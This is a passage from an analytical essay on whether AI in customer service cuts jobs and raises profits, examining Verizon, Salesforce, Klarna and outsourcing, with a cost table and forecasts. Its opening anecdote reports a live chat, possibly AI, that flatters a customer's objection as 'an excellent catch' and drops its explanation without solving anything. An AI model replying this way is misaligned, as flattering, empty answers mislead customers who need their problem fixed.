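Reports of bad AI service can be just as hard to interpret. *Verizon Replacing Its Customer Service Personnel With AI Has Turned Live Chat* (Sohail, 2026) describes a customer of the American phone company who asked its live chat why the service at home was so poor. The chat said the cause was an old address on the account. When the customer replied that someone else on the block had the same problem, the chat called this "an excellent catch" and withdrew the explanation.

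The article presents this as the result of replacing people with AI, but its evidence is a single Reddit discussion. The customer referred to a "rep", so a human agent could have been sending replies drafted by AI, in which case the failure would be in a tool that assists agents, not in a chatbot that had replaced one. The article also gives no figures for Verizon's staff or for complaints before and after the change. The exchange is a good example of a chatbot-like reply that sounds helpful and solves nothing, but one conversation can't show whether Verizon's service got worse.

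### Outsourced agents

Firms that cut outsourced agents may not report any layoffs. If AI leaves fewer requests for human agents, a firm can buy fewer hours from the outsourcing company. That company may then move its agents to another client, leave vacancies unfilled or dismiss people. A survey of the firms that buy the service could miss any jobs lost this way. Staff numbers at a single outsourcing company can overstate the jobs lost to AI, because the company also loses work when a client switches to a competitor.

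Moneycontrol Hindi's *कॉल सेंटर वर्कर्स की जगह ले रहा AI* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the decline in call-centre jobs could hit India and the Philippines hardest. Agents there cost less than American agents, which is a reason to expect the opposite, at least at first. An American firm with agents at home and in these countries would save more by replacing the American ones with a chatbot.

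On the other hand, firms tend to offshore the requests that are easiest to standardise, which a chatbot is also most likely to resolve. Ending a contract may also be easier than dismissing employees. A country where call centres provide a large share of office jobs could therefore suffer more, even if AI replaces a smaller share of its agents.

When an outsourcing company cuts staff, its profit may rise or fall depending on how clients pay. Suppose it charges $2 per request and an agent costs it $1.80, leaving a profit of $0.20. If a chatbot then resolves a fifth of the requests at $0.99 each, and failed attempts cost nothing, the average cost falls to $1.64 and the profit rises to $0.36. Revenue stays the same until clients demand a lower price. If the company charges by the agent hour instead, it immediately loses the revenue from a fifth of the work, so its profit could fall with the same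 staff cuts.

### Looking for the savings in the accounts

Salesforce claims to save $100 million a year, so its accounts should be a good place to look for savings. They include customer support in the cost of subscription and support, which the table compares with the related revenue. The full-year figures come from the company's annual report, Salesforce (2026). The quarterly figures come from its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026), except those for July, which come from a copy of the next filing published by OpenCapital (2026).

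| Period | Cost | Revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | $6,198 million | $35,679 million | 17.4% |
| Year to January 2026 | $6,796 million | $39,388 million | 17.3% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $1,611 million | $9,297 million | 17.3% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $1,953 million | $10,593 million | 18.4% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | $1,645 million | $9,690 million | 17.0% |
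| Quarter to July 2026 | $2,021 million | $10,820 million | 18.7% |

The cost grew slightly more slowly than revenue in the year to January 2026, then much faster. But it also includes data centres, fees for other companies' technology and the gradual write-off of software that Salesforce gained by buying other firms. Salesforce attributes the increase in the April quarter mainly to the cost of delivering its service and to write-offs, largely from its purchase of the data company Informatica.

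The small improvement in the full-year figures came from lower write-offs of acquired software, which fell from $750 million to $692 million, not from support. Without the write-offs, the cost would have risen from 15.3% to 15.5% of revenue. Salesforce says higher spending on employees was one of the main reasons its costs went up.

None of this contradicts the claimed saving. A saving of $100 million a year is $25 million a quarter, and the cost line rose by $342 million between the two April quarters. Support could have become much cheaper while other costs in the line rose. Salesforce also runs AI for its clients and probably records some of the cost in the same line, so an increase there could even mean that its AI business is growing.

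Klarna's profit has improved, but mostly for reasons other than its use of AI in customer service. Payment Expert's *Klarna posts record sales but slips back into loss* (2025) reports that Klarna's revenue grew by 108% from the third quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, while its operating expenses rose by only 2%. The company still made a loss. The slow growth in expenses is impressive, but the figure covers all departments, and Klarna was also using AI in marketing and internal work.

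In the second quarter of 2026, Klarna's adjusted operating income was $91 million, up from about $29 million a year earlier. Its transaction margin (roughly revenue minus the costs of payments, funding and bad loans) rose by about $132 million, more than twice the $62 million rise in operating income. Growth in the lending and payments business is therefore enough to explain the higher profit, without any new savings from customer service. Siemiatkowski credited customers who used Klarna for more of their everyday spending.

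Klarna says it has saved $60 million. Even if it saved that much every year, the saving would be only about 1.4% of revenue at the 2026 rate. A saving of that size is valuable to a company with a small profit margin, but a slight change in how many borrowers repay their loans could hide it.

### What would show a gain in profit

A firm could show how much AI saved by publishing the full cost of customer service separately, including outsourced agents, AI fees, specialists and severance pay. It would also need to publish the number of requests it received and how many it actually resolved. If the total cost fell from $10 million to $8 million while requests fell by 20% because of weak sales, AI would not have saved anything per request. If requests rose by 20% and the total cost stayed the same, AI might have saved a good deal even if nobody lost a job.

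The best evidence would come from a firm that introduced AI in randomly chosen regions or product lines a year before the rest, then compared costs, repeat purchases and cancellations between the two groups. The comparison would have to run long enough to capture revenue lost from customers who left without saying so, since that loss appears only later. If each region has its own team of agents, the firm should also compare how long customers wait for an agent.

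Even a real saving may not raise profit for long. If all the phone companies in a country cut their service costs by $5 per customer, competition could force them to lower their prices by about as much. They would then employ fewer agents and earn about the same profit. Only the first companies to automate, or those with few competitors, would keep most of the gain. Without such competition, an increase in profit might come partly from customers who gave up on getting a refund.

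### Whether larger cuts are coming

The best reason to expect larger cuts is that staffing changes more slowly than software. In Gibson's article, Gartner analyst Emily Potosky says most of the ways leaders reshape their workforce are indirect and take time. A firm has to test a chatbot, connect it to existing systems and wait for staff to leave. Many of the cuts that leaders reported in 2026 would therefore reflect decisions about older, weaker chatbots. The best models have since become much better at difficult requests, as the banking benchmark shows.

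AI could also handle more requests at some large firms. According to Salesforce's annual report, an AI agent at Southwest Airlines resolves 20% of the airline's 20 million requests a year, or four million. If that rate doubled, the agent would take over another four million without Southwest having to win over any new kind of customer.

However, the share of organisations with AI-driven job cuts hardly changed between the two autumn surveys, although AI improved a great deal between them. Even with a better model, a firm may not let its chatbot pay refunds, and customers may not choose to use it. The requests left to human agents take longer to handle, and easier service may lead customers to make more requests. Some laws also limit how far a firm can replace agents with AI. The examples of Salesforce and Uber suggest that companies sometimes attribute job cuts to AI when there are several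 causes, perhaps because investors would rather hear about new technology than about a company having hired too many people.

Small differences in assumptions about how fast agent numbers will fall lead to very different forecasts. If the numbers continued to fall by 3.5% every 18 months, they would be about 9% lower at the end of 2030 than at the end of 2026. If the share of organisations making cuts doubled to 42% and the average cut rose to 30%, the total fall over the same four years would be about 30%. A forecast that extrapolates from past employment trends will tend towards the 9% figure, and one based on what AI could do will tend towards 30% or more.

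The evidence so far fits the slower path better, but a 2026 survey can't rule out a sudden change. The share of firms with hiring freezes is probably a better early sign than the number of announced layoffs. If firms with freezes can serve as many customers a year later without filling the vacant jobs, and fewer customers have to contact them again, they will have good reason to make the cuts permanent.
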